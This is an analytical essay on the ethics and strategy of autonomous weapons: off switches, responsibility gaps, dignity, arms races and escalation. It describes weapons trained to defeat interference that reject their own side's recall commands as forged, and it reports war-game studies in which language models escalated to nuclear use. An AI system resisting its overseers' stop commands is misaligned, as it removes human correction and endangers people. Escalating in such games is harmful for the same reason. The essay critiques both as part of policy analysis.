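Commanders might also treat a machine's failure to object as proof that an attack is lawful. Briggs and Scheutz's other experiment suggests that people take a robot's objections seriously. They asked people to order a robot to knock down towers of cans, including one the robot said it was proud of building. Everyone ordered that tower knocked down when the robot complied without protest, but 12 of 23 people left it standing when the robot protested.

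As a reasonable compromise, the weapon could block the attack, send its operators the picture, and report which rule applied. A second officer could then confirm the order if the facts are doubtful, but the attack should stay blocked if the link is down.

### Orders to fire and orders to stop

A designer can let a weapon refuse an order to fire without letting it refuse an order to stop. Such a weapon attacks only if its own side has authorised the attack, its checks find no prohibition, and no genuine stop command has arrived.

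One good reason to treat the two orders differently is that an order to fire may be a war crime, whereas an order to stop attacking almost never breaks the law of war. Another is that a weapon able to refuse an order to stop would, like the drone that mistook a hospital for a barracks, use its own software to judge an order that may be meant to correct that software's mistake.

"Stop" needs a careful definition, though. An order to "stop checking for hospitals" makes an attack more likely, so the weapon should treat it like an order to fire. A drone that cut its engine over a market when told to stop could also kill people. The rule should therefore cover commands to stop using force, and the weapon should respond to them with a safe action its designer chose beforehand.

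The rule is hardest to defend when stopping leads to deaths. Suppose a missile-defence battery protecting a city detects what looks like an incoming missile, and its own side orders it to cease fire. If the object is a missile and the battery obeys, 40 people will die. If it is a friendly jet and the battery fires, the crew of two will die. Let *s* be the probability that the order is right. Obeying leads to 40(1 − *s*) deaths on average and refusing leads to 2*s*, so obeying is better only if *s* is above about 95 percent. If the object is either a missile or an airliner with 290 people on board, obeying is better whenever *s* is above about 12 percent.

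A battery that always obeys an order to stop will sometimes let people die whom it could have saved. But it can't reliably identify those cases. The Patriot system that shot down the British Tornado had classified the plane as a missile, so a battery that could refuse to stop whenever it classified a target as a missile would have refused then too. A battery's operators may have information that its radar lacks, such as a flight plan or a radio call from the pilot. The ICRC notes that crews can cancel or suspend attacks by the automatic defences on ships and vehicles, so armed forces already accept some risk of a mistaken order to stop.

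Designers can also reduce the risk without letting the battery refuse. The controls could let the crew hold fire on one object at a time, so that sparing a suspected friendly jet doesn't leave the city undefended. If commanders fear that one officer might panic or betray them, they could require two people to shut down the whole battery during an attack. This would be too slow for a ship's close-in gun, but it could work for a battery with a minute to spare. The rule would settle in advance who can give the order, and the battery would obey it whatever its radar showed.

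## Who answers for a machine's killing, and whether it wrongs the victim

When a missile-defence battery shoots down a friendly jet, investigators can ask the officer with the authority to stop it why she didn't. If a weapon chose its own target and nobody could have stopped it, they may have nobody to ask. Some philosophers think this alone makes such a weapon wrong to use. Others think a machine's decision to kill wrongs the victim even if someone answers for it afterwards. Neither objection depends on the machine making many mistakes, so better sensors wouldn't resolve either one.

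### Sparrow's argument

In Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), an aircraft directed by sophisticated artificial intelligence bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft hasn't misidentified them. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a pilot had done this, it would be a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try for it. His argument runs roughly as follows:

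1. It is wrong to use a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmer can't fairly answer for what a fully autonomous weapon does.
3. Neither can the commander who sent it.
4. Neither can the machine.
5. So it is wrong to use a fully autonomous weapon.

Philosophers use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that somebody ought to answer for but nobody fairly can. Sparrow thinks that a side that kills without anyone accepting responsibility treats its enemies like vermin, and that the relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why. Responsibility also matters for a practical reason, since the law can't deter war crimes if there is nobody to prosecute. He accepts that accidents sometimes leave nobody to blame, and objects only to weapons that would regularly do so.

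Sparrow uses "autonomous" in a much stronger sense than the American directive does. He has in mind a machine that learns from experience and acts on goals and beliefs it can revise. By that standard, a loitering munition that hunts for tanks is just another long-range weapon. No weapon known to be in service fits his description well, so his conclusion applies mainly to future weapons.

### The programmer and the machine

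Sparrow gives two reasons why blaming the programmers would often be unfair. First, they may have warned the buyers that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong people, in which case the buyers accepted the risk. Second, a machine that learns may act in ways its programmers could neither predict nor control, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their adult children do.

But engineers control a weapon far more closely than parents control a child. They can stop it from learning once it leaves the factory, and they choose what it is rewarded for. If they reward a drone only for reaching its target and it later ignores a recall, they can't call this unforeseeable, because the reward they chose favored ignoring the recall. A designer who deliberately makes a weapon resist being stopped has even less of an excuse.

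It may still be hard to identify which engineer to hold responsible. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns, then its special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, noted that a great many people would help make such a weapon, and that probably none of them would understand how all its parts interact. Victims might sue the manufacturer, as people do over faulty cars, but they would have to sue in a foreign country and often couldn't afford it.

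Sparrow argues that a machine can be held responsible only if it can be punished. A court could lock a robot up, damage it, or dock its wages if it earned any. He counts these as punishment only if the robot suffers in a way that would make people feel they had wronged it if it turned out to be innocent. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war would be no better than sending a human soldier, and the army would lose its main reason for building it.

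The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this part of the argument. But even if there were a reason to punish a robot, it is hard to see what the penalty would be. A machine that tolerates shutdown loses nothing by its own objectives when it is switched off. Engineers could retrain it not to repeat the attack, but that would be a repair rather than a punishment, and the relatives of the dead soldiers would still have nobody to accuse.

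### The commander

Sparrow accepts that an officer who orders artillery fire is responsible if some of the shells land in the wrong place, because she accepted that risk. He would say the same of an autonomous weapon that was merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the officer's orders influence what it does without determining it. The more the weapon decides for itself, he argues, the less fair it is to blame her.

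He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to be responsible themselves. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) draw the opposite lesson. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children in central Africa, and Simpson and Müller have no doubt that Kony and his lieutenants are responsible for the killings those children carried out. They contrast this with the murder of James Bulger, a toddler whom two ten-year-old boys abducted from an English shopping centre in 1993. They think nobody was fully responsible for his death if the boys' parents couldn't have foreseen it.

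The difference is that Kony gave the children weapons and led them into situations where unjust killings were likely. A commander who launches an armed machine also supplies the weapon and chooses the situation. Kony wanted the unjust killings, but she can be responsible without wanting them. Simpson and Müller point out that it is negligent to hand a learner the keys to a car and leave him unsupervised, even with good intentions. Their reply is convincing for a weapon that wasn't ready for its task, but less so for one that had passed every reasonable test, because using it wouldn't have been negligent.

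Other philosophers answer Sparrow by looking at what the commander controls. Suppose she sends a drone to patrol a region out of radio contact, and it bombs a truck. She controlled whether there was any risk of a bombing, since the drone would otherwise have stayed in its hangar, though the same order might have led it to bomb a different truck or none. Like a man who lets a tiger loose in a town, she can't excuse herself by saying that she didn't choose the victim.

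On this view, the commander must answer for taking the risk but may not be to blame. If a lifeboat crew drowns, the person who sent it into the storm has to explain that decision, and may have had good reasons for it.

This shows that somebody is answerable, but for less than Sparrow wanted. If one mission in 20 ends in a mistaken attack, a commander who launches 100 drones can expect about five. She can explain why she accepted that number, but she can't tell any of the victims why the weapon attacked them and not someone else.

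### Without a way to call it back

An off switch gives the commander more to answer for. Suppose two commanders each launch a drone at an enemy barracks. Ten minutes later, each sees on another camera that the soldiers there have come outside and are lying on the ground with their hands on their heads. One commander can send a stop command, which works nine times out of ten. If she doesn't send it, she is responsible for the soldiers' deaths, almost as if she had ordered the drone to kill prisoners. The other commander's drone has no receiver, so she can't stop it and has to answer only for launching it.

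Both commanders had the same control at launch. After the surrender, the first can reduce the chance of an unlawful attack from near certainty to about 10 percent, but the second, whose drone has no receiver, can't change it. The second commander is therefore responsible only for a risk, while the first is also responsible for the outcome.

Whoever removes a military robot's off switch must answer for deaths that a stop command would have prevented, just as a shipowner who leaves the lifeboats ashore to save weight must answer for the passengers who drown. But the people responsible may be a committee that approved the design ten years before the attack, out of a reasonable concern that an enemy might steal the codes. Its members would be answering for a general policy, and most of them may have since left the army.

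A weapon that resists its own side is worse than one that can't be recalled. The second commander at least knew at launch that she couldn't recall her drone. Suppose a third commander has a drone with a working receiver, but its training has rewarded it for defeating interference. She sees the surrender and sends the recall command in time, but the drone classifies the command as forged and attacks. She has done everything anyone could ask of her after launch. If nobody had warned her that the drone might do this, it would be unfair to blame her for the deaths.

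Sparrow's premise about the commander is therefore most plausible for the kind of weapon that the argument for an exception recommends. He expected armed forces to move toward such weapons, partly because of jamming and partly because combat would become too fast for people. He thought that once one country had weapons that needed no oversight, the others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

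### What the law can do about the gap

Under the legal doctrine of command responsibility, a commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. Heyns considers whether the doctrine could cover machines, but doubts that commanders would understand a weapon's programming well enough to be criminally liable. The doctrine also assumes that a subordinate has committed a crime, which normally requires a guilty mind, and that the commander could have punished him.

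Whether a weapon has an off switch can also affect who is legally responsible for its attacks. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that founded the International Criminal Court, a commander can be held responsible for crimes by her forces if she had effective control of them and failed to take the necessary measures "within his or her power". Sending a stop command is such a measure, but if the weapon can't receive one, she can't prevent the attack after launch. An army could therefore reduce its officers' legal exposure by buying weapons that they can't recall. The law could avoid this by making the officials who approve such a weapon liable for mistakes that a recall would have stopped.

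Schieman thinks the existing ideas about responsibility are enough. When soldiers commit a massacre, they share the blame with the officers who ordered or allowed it. Sparrow worries that with a machine, nobody bears the soldier's share. Schieman treats the machine as a sophisticated tool, so responsibility for its killings falls on the people who use it and those above them. This works for most weapons in service but is less satisfying in the third commander's case, because tools don't usually reject an order to stop.

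Other doctrines in criminal law could also apply. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses a survey of them by the legal scholar Neha Jain. Under one, a man who tricks a small child into carrying a bomb counts as the bomber, and a court could treat an officer who knowingly sends a machine to attack prisoners the same way. That doctrine doesn't cover an officer who didn't expect the weapon to act as it did, though a court could still find her reckless or negligent if she had ignored warnings about it.

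Another approach is for somebody to accept responsibility beforehand. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of sufficiently high standing could sign a "blank check" for whatever the machines do. This answers part of Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, since a general who volunteered to take the blame has little reason to object to it. The general would probably also ask harder questions about the weapon. But the relatives also wanted to know why somebody died, and having someone accept the blame doesn't explain that.

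Better records might help establish who is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills. Heyns suggests requiring recording devices on these weapons and a review of all the footage after each killing. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026) goes further and argues that machines can make it easier to hold commanders to account. Soldiers' decisions are hard to reconstruct because they are shaped by fear, faulty memory and lack of time. A machine can keep a detailed log of the information it used and the options it rejected. This is a good point, provided the log also records every stop command and how the weapon responded. Investigators could then distinguish a commander who did nothing from one whose order the drone ignored. In the second case, though, the log would clear the commander without making anyone else responsible for the killing.

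Heyns also thinks the law may need to place more emphasis on state responsibility. A state can owe compensation without any individual being guilty. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner that the Vincennes shot down, though it didn't admit legal liability and no officer stood trial. An autonomous weapon need not make holding a state responsible harder, because the state that used it is usually easy to identify. State payments give individual officers little reason to be careful, but they could give a government reason to buy weapons it can stop.

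### A risk that people could accept

Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's first premise, that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can answer for the deaths it typically causes. They compare this to ordinary engineering. If a bridge with a five-ton limit collapses because a lorry driver took seven tons over it, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the engineer used too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But if the bridge meets a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years flood sweeps it away, nobody is to blame, because building it to survive such a flood would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

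An autonomous weapon would also have to meet a standard of reliability. Suppose the standard allows it to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, because nothing safer is possible. Regulators would be to blame for not enforcing this standard, engineers for not meeting it, and commanders for using the weapon in conditions it wasn't built for. If they all did their jobs, some civilians would still die, and nobody would be to blame. Simpson and Müller accept this gap in responsibility. They think such a death infringes the victim's rights but needn't be an injustice.

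A single death can't show whether the weapon meets the standard, just as one patient's hallucinations can't show whether a malaria drug is too dangerous. Even 100 attacks provide little evidence. A weapon that hits a civilian in 1 percent of its attacks has about a 26 percent chance of hitting civilians in two or more of 100 attacks, while one that is twice as dangerous has about a 40 percent chance of doing so in one or none. Regulators would need records of many hundreds of attacks, or very realistic tests, before they could say whether anyone was at fault.

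An obvious objection is that civilians never agreed to this risk, which they run so that the other side's soldiers can stay at home. Simpson and Müller answer with an example that they adapt from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face some risk of death, and a government can change the risk in different ways:

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
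| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people; 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| G | None for 10 million people; 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E but seems wrong, because it makes a million people five times less safe for the benefit of the rest. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everybody safer than before. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like G, because the attacker's soldiers escape the risk altogether and the other side's civilians face less danger than they would from human soldiers. They require that the weapon be less dangerous to those civilians than an all-human force, and that its risk to them be as low as is technologically feasible.

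The first condition should be stricter and require that the risk fall for every group that can be identified in advance. In a village of 1,000 people, soldiers might put each person at a 10 in 1,000 risk of being killed, so that ten would die on average. A machine might lower that risk to 2 in 1,000 for 900 of them, but sometimes mistake irrigation pipes for gun barrels, so that the 100 farmers who carry pipes on their pickup trucks face a risk of 30 in 1,000. The expected number of deaths would fall from 10 to 4.8, which satisfies the condition as Simpson and Müller state it. But for the farmers this is policy F, and they could fairly reject the weapon on the same grounds that Simpson and Müller use to reject F.

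The second condition bears on whether a designer may leave out the off switch. In the ammunition store example, a switch that stops 90 percent of mistaken attacks lowers the chance of one from 5 percent to 0.5 percent per mission. Forged stop commands make the drone less useful without putting civilians in more danger. A designer who left out the switch to keep the enemy from using it would therefore be choosing a higher risk to civilians than the technology makes necessary. Simpson and Müller might permit this if keeping the switch would make the weapon nearly worthless, since they ask only for reasonable precautions. They couldn't permit it merely because the switch would make some missions fail.

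Simpson and Müller's argument also assumes that the war would happen with or without autonomous weapons, and they acknowledge that such weapons might make governments more willing to fight. With that reservation, their argument is stronger than Sparrow's for most weapons. People already tolerate tragic deaths from bridges and medicines for which nobody is to blame, as long as somebody had a duty to make such deaths unlikely. Sparrow's objection remains strong for a weapon that its commander has tried and failed to stop.

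### The argument from dignity

The other objection would remain even if a commander could answer for every death. *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012) argues that people and states have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a human has determined, in each case, that the force is morally and legally legitimate. Asaro bases this duty on the human rights to life and due process. His *On Banning Autonomous Lethal Systems* adds that the rules of distinction, proportionality and military necessity already implicitly require human judgement.

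Heyns asks whether it might be inherently wrong to let machines decide which people to kill, including enemy soldiers, even if the machines obeyed the law of war and saved lives on average. On this view, a human being must decide to use lethal force and take moral responsibility for each life lost, which a machine can't do because it doesn't understand what death is. Heyns compares using such weapons to pest control. He notes that people already let machines call the lines at tennis matches but don't let them decide court cases, and that legal systems are reluctant to try defendants in their absence. If such killing is inherently wrong, he thinks no other consideration can justify it.

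Human Rights Watch makes a similar case, arguing that algorithms dehumanise their targets by reducing them to data points.

The 1997 landmine treaty is weak evidence that governments accepted the dignity argument. Heyns says they banned mines partly because a mine, too, can't understand what a life is. But the treaty bans only anti-personnel mines. Anti-vehicle mines remain legal, although they are just as mindless and kill the people inside the vehicles. The treaty was mainly meant to prevent harm to civilians, many of whom stepped on mines long after the fighting had ended. Someone who believes in the dignity argument can still consistently oppose every kind of mine.

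Artillery is a harder case for the dignity argument. A gunner who fires at map coordinates usually doesn't know who is there, and the people under the shells are little more than data points to him. If dignity requires somebody to consider each victim as an individual, artillery routinely violates it. If it requires only that a person decide to use force at a particular place and time, a commander who activates a weapon over a small area for ten minutes seems to meet the requirement. Asaro's demand for a human decision "in each and every case" clearly rules out a weapon that searches for targets across a province for days. It doesn't settle the small-area case because, like Article 36's standard, it leaves unclear what counts as one attack.

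### Acting for the right reasons

A soldier can also kill without thinking. A frightened sentry may fire at a shape in the dark and never wonder who it was. The usual reply is that he could have thought about it, and that others can blame him because he didn't.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) argue in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules can't reproduce it. They also argue that even a machine whose choices matched those of the best human soldier wouldn't be acting for the right reasons, because it has no reasons in the moral sense. They compare it with a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity, but who attacks only lawful targets. His victims are the same people another soldier would have killed, yet most people would rather not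 send him.

The comparison shows why good results might not be enough, but it also shows that the objection has limits. If the racist were the only available soldier who could stop a massacre, his commander should send him. Bad reasons, or the lack of any, make a killing worse in one respect, but saving enough lives can outweigh that.

The racist also differs from a machine because he has contempt for his victims, while a machine has no attitude towards them. An artillery shell has none either, and people judge artillery fire by the reasons of the officer who ordered it. A defender of autonomous weapons can say that their killings should likewise be judged by the reasons of the commander who launched them. Purves and his co-authors would answer that she let the machine choose the target, so her reasons weren't reasons for killing that particular person.

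How much an attack reflects the commander's own reasons depends partly on whether she can stop the weapon. Suppose she watches through its camera as it closes on an enemy soldier. He is a lawful target, but he is dragging a wounded friend towards a ditch, and she decides to spare him. The law of war doesn't require this. Heyns values the possibility of such mercy because soldiers sometimes do more than the law requires, and a machine built to meet the legal minimum won't. With an off switch, the commander can still show mercy, and if she lets the attack continue, she does so for her own reasons. If nobody can stop the weapon after launch, she can no longer show mercy, even if the weapon follows every rule.

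Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, doubts that people deserve so much credit. He challenges the arguments that machines may not kill because they aren't human, including the claims that a soldier must suffer psychologically or risk his own life to kill legitimately. His challenge has some merit. Few soldiers have time to reflect on the value of an enemy's life, and the pilot of a remote-controlled drone runs almost no physical risk. But even occasional mercy from a commander matters to the soldier by the ditch.

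### Would the victims care who decided?

People have a much stronger interest in staying alive than in who or what decides to kill them. If a villager would face a 10 in 1,000 risk of death from soldiers and a 6 in 1,000 risk from a machine, she has an excellent reason to prefer the machine. Critics of the dignity argument conclude that refusing to use the machine would sacrifice her to a principle that doesn't benefit her. Their conclusion depends on machines making fewer errors than soldiers, as Arkin predicts, but the dignity argument was supposed to hold even if they do.

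Defenders of the argument can reply that people may fairly complain about their treatment even if it improved their chances. Suppose a judge lets a very accurate program decide her cases without reading any of them. Fewer innocent people go to prison, but those who do can still reasonably complain that nobody listened. Avoiding that complaint isn't worth sending more innocent people to prison, and for the same reason Heyns seems wrong to treat dignity as overriding.

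The appeal to survival is also stronger for civilians than for enemy soldiers. A more accurate weapon is safer for civilians but more dangerous for the soldier it targets, so he can't be expected to welcome it. He may lawfully be killed, but whatever he is owed as a human being still counts against the weapon, and no gain in his own safety offsets it.

Another response is that the comparison leaves out how such weapons affect the people who use them. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2022 post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, counts this effect as an advantage. Fewer young people would have to make life-and-death decisions, so fewer would suffer psychological harm or carry the guilt of a wrongful killing. *Crimes of Dispassion* describes the same change as a danger. Killing becomes easier when an authority has approved it, when it is routine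 and when the victims seem less than human, and the paper argues that autonomous weapons strengthen all three effects. If that is right, the 6 in 1,000 might not last, because people who feel less about each death may gradually accept more of them. This is a serious possibility, but researchers would need to test it.

Simpson and Müller expect the horror of death by robot to fade. They compare it to the dislike of taxes that leads some people to choose a higher price over a lower one that includes tax. New machines often alarm people at first, but shoppers soon got used to self-checkout tills. They add that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, as with a punch in the mouth, and that nobody now considers artillery more insulting than a bayonet. But familiarity can also dull a justified reaction. Torturing suspects was normal in European courts for centuries, and it was still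 disrespectful.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow looks for a firmer basis for objecting to autonomous weapons in the idea that even enemies in war must have some relationship of respect. He concedes that the case for calling these weapons evil in themselves is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but he still thinks it is strong enough to justify a ban.

Opponents of these weapons disagree about how much to rely on dignity. Amanda Sharkey (2018) advises against resting the case on it alone, because the concept is ambiguous and other weapons violate it too. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* would put dignity first. An advantage is that the objection will still apply when engineers build a machine that can tell a civilian from a combatant. But dignity alone gives no grounds for preferring that machine to a much more dangerous one, which is a good reason to follow Sharkey's advice.

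The dignity argument applies only to weapons that attack people. Leonard Kahn (2022) shares the concern behind a complete ban, which he calls "Prohibitionism", but looks for a narrower alternative. One way to narrow the ban is to exempt weapons that target only objects, such as a ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles. Such a gun could still mistake an airliner for a missile, and in that case a sailor's ability to stop it would matter more than the dignity argument.

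## Arms races, accidental escalation and the power of whoever gives the orders

A weapon could obey the law of war in every attack and still make wars more frequent or harder to end. It might also prevent some wars. The outcome depends on how governments behave once they and their rivals own many such weapons.

### The case for building them

Marks (2020), in *The Case for Killer Robots*, defends autonomous weapons mainly as a deterrent, because an enemy who fears a country's weapons is less likely to attack it. Marks, an engineer whose radar research the Pentagon has funded, gives the example of President Reagan's plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. He credits the plan with frightening the Soviet leadership into offering concessions in 1986 and helping to end the Cold War. Historians disagree about how much it mattered, because the Soviet economy was already in trouble and the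 plan never produced a working shield.

Autonomy is also hard to demonstrate. Analysts can count ships and tanks in satellite pictures, but they can't see whether a drone's software waits for permission to attack, and a government that published the software would help its enemies defeat the drone. After running a war game, the American research organisation RAND suggested in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. A likely reason is that killing sailors risks a much larger war than sinking uncrewed ships.

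The claim that machines save soldiers' lives is easier to accept. Marks describes drones that map the inside of an enemy building before anyone goes in. A government needs a good reason to send a 19-year-old when it could send a machine.

Marks also argues that abstaining gives the advantage to less scrupulous states. He thinks that no ban can hold, because governments more interested in power than peace will build the weapons anyway, and that a swarm of drones that waits for human approval will lose to one that reacts in milliseconds. This is convincing for defences against fast attacks but weaker for other weapons, since a country can answer a swarm with guns, nets and jammers instead of a swarm of its own. And the advantage comes from speed, which doesn't require a weapon to ignore its commanders. Marks himself wants human supervision wherever possible.

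### Whether cheaper war means more war

Leaders who expect few casualties among their own troops may be quicker to use force. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air campaign in Libya didn't amount to "hostilities" under the law that limits wars without congressional approval, partly because American forces faced little risk of casualties. That campaign used crewed aircraft as well as drones, so it is evidence about low-risk war in general.

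Drones can also make a crisis easier to contain. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump said he had called off a retaliatory strike because killing about 150 people wouldn't have been proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg reported in 2022 that in war games with military officers and other security professionals, players who lost a drone retaliated less than players who lost a crewed aircraft.

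Drones therefore seem to make small uses of force more tempting and responses to such force milder. Whether drones save lives overall depends on how many more wars there are. Suppose a small war kills 50 of the attacker's soldiers and 200 people on the other side, and machines cut these numbers to 0 and 150. Total deaths fall as long as the number of wars rises by less than two-thirds. But deaths on the other side increase if the number of wars rises by more than a third, while none of the attacker's soldiers die however many wars their government starts. Simpson and Müller's defence of these weapons assumed that the same wars would happen with or without them.

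### When two fast systems meet

Escalation is accidental when it starts with something nobody ordered, such as a software fault, and inadvertent when someone acts deliberately but misjudges the effect. Fast autonomous systems could cause both. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* mentions the fear of "flash wars", in which machines on both sides react to each other before people can intervene.

Suppose two navies have systems that return fire ten seconds after an attack, firing 1.5 times as many shots as they received. A faulty sensor causes a single shot. After one minute the latest reply is about 11 shots, and after two minutes it is about 130. If a commander needs two minutes to understand what is happening, the battle is already large by the time they can stop it.

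One side's restraint can be enough to prevent this. The exchange dies out if the product of the two multipliers is less than 1, so a navy facing an enemy at 1.5 could set its own system to 0.6. Setting it to 0.8 would only slow the growth. Choosing the right setting is difficult because the enemy's multiplier is a military secret.

Testing can't remove the danger either. Marks points out that the number of situations a weapon might face grows much faster than its complexity. A system that depends on 20 yes-or-no conditions has about a million combinations to check. Two such systems facing each other have about a trillion, and neither side can test its software against the other's.

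A similar accident happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading contributed to a fall of about 9 percent in American share prices. Prices began to recover after an exchange in Chicago automatically paused trading in one important contract for five seconds, and they regained most of the loss within minutes. Two navies have no equivalent institution with the power to pause them both.

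The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) warns that if combat becomes too fast for people, they could lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. A ceasefire depends on each side seeing the other stop. If one side's drones keep attacking for an hour after their commanders agree to stop, the other side may think the agreement was a trick.

### Petrov's false alarm

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and relations with the United States were very bad. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no proof, but he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellite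 system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

Petrov couldn't launch missiles himself, and officers above him might have doubted the alarm too, so nobody knows whether he prevented a nuclear war. But his reasoning was good. To use invented numbers, if the chance of an attack on a given night is 1 in 100,000 and the chance of a false alarm is 1 in 1,000, an alarm means an attack only about 1 percent of the time. If only one attack in 50 would start with so few missiles, the figure falls to about 0.02 percent.

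A programmer could write this calculation into a warning system, but only by anticipating an alarm for exactly this kind of attack, whereas Petrov thought of the calculation within minutes. Johnson, in an article on nuclear strategy, argues that using AI in place of human critical thinking, empathy and intuition will be fundamentally destabilising. That seems too strong as a general rule, because the crew of the Vincennes overruled a computer that was right. Petrov had a reason for doubt that didn't come from the satellites and enough time to act on it, and an automatic response to the satellite data would have allowed for neither.

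### A war game with machines on both sides

RAND's war game was set in an East Asian conflict in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea all used many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation published an account of the moves in December 2020.

China first declared that it would impose its will on the region, and the United States responded with a largely ineffective cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. The United States and Japan next held exercises near the disputed Senkaku Islands and set their ships' missile defences to fully autonomous to show resolve. China only watched. Then, on the advice of its AI, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, which baffled the Americans. When the blockade failed, Chinese forces sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed submarine-hunting aircraft. The United States and Japan replied by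 sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China launched a full-scale missile attack on their fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. The published sequence of moves suggests that the sides also escalated because attacks on uncrewed ships and aircraft seemed minor. Those attacks brought both sides close to a fight in which people would die, and the side that relied mainly on human decisions was the one that killed the submarine's crew. This qualifies the lesson from the 2019 drone incident, because a series of mild provocations may not produce a mild response.

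RAND judged that escalation is least likely when people make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting, and most likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The safer arrangement had a drawback in the wargame, because it left the United States and Japan reacting to China's moves. A single game with imaginary technology can suggest such problems but can't show how common they would be.

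### Language models in nuclear crises

Researchers can run games with language models hundreds of times. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, the two models in a game forecast each other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Sometimes the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one, and only that model was told it was an accident.

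Claude reached or passed the level of using tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. GPT-5.2 rarely went that far in games without a deadline, but did so in every game with one. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering.

All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident turned each into all-out war. When a leader escalates almost that far, a malfunction can start an all-out war.

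These games probably exaggerate the danger. Every game ended with a winner, which gave players little reason to concede, and the models had no indication that real people would die. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler test. It varied the country and wording in 151 scenarios to produce 9,514 questions, and eight models answered each question five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM. Nearly all of GLM's nuclear choices were threats.

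The two sets of results are closer than they look, because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. If a model had a 15 percent chance of choosing a nuclear option on each turn, and its choices were independent, it would have about a 91 percent chance of choosing one at least once in 15 turns. A low rate per decision can therefore add up to a high risk over a long crisis.

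The models were also inconsistent. All five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43 percent of the time, and seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Military staff could learn little from a single test about what a model would recommend the next day.

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither experiment involved a machine with launch authority, so both are more relevant to advisers like the one in RAND's game that proposed blockading a single port.

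### A race to make weapons harder to stop

The choice about off switches can become an arms race. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to keep their weapons easy for their own side to stop or to make them hard for anyone to stop, perhaps by removing the radio link. If only one country makes its weapons hard to stop, it gains 4 points from the military advantage and the other loses 4. But each country also loses points from clashes that nobody can halt, on average 1 point if one country has hard-to-stop weapons and 3 if both do. The table gives A's score first.

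| | B's weapons are easy to stop | B's weapons are hard to stop |
|---|---|---|
| A's weapons are easy to stop | 0, 0 | −5, 3 |
| A's weapons are hard to stop | 3, −5 | −3, −3 |

A scores higher by making its weapons hard to stop, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore end up with −3, although both would prefer 0. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Governments can change some of the numbers that determine this result. If signed commands and links that resist jamming reduce the advantage from 4 points to 0.5, A does better by keeping its weapons easy to stop whatever B does. This is the most promising solution because it needs no agreement. Participants in a tabletop game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution reached a similar conclusion about a related problem. According to Breaking Defense, they thought the United States should adopt safety protocols for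 drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused to or cheated. However, those protocols aim to prevent collisions and unwanted escalation, and following them in peacetime is a smaller sacrifice than losing weapons in battle.

Suppose instead that hard-to-stop weapons endanger both countries even if only one has them, so that each country loses 5 points if one has them and 7 if both do. A then does best by copying B. Both can safely keep their off switches if each trusts the other to do the same, so inspections would help. But a country could remove the off switch with a software update the day after the inspectors left, and inspectors who examined the receiver might learn how to attack it.

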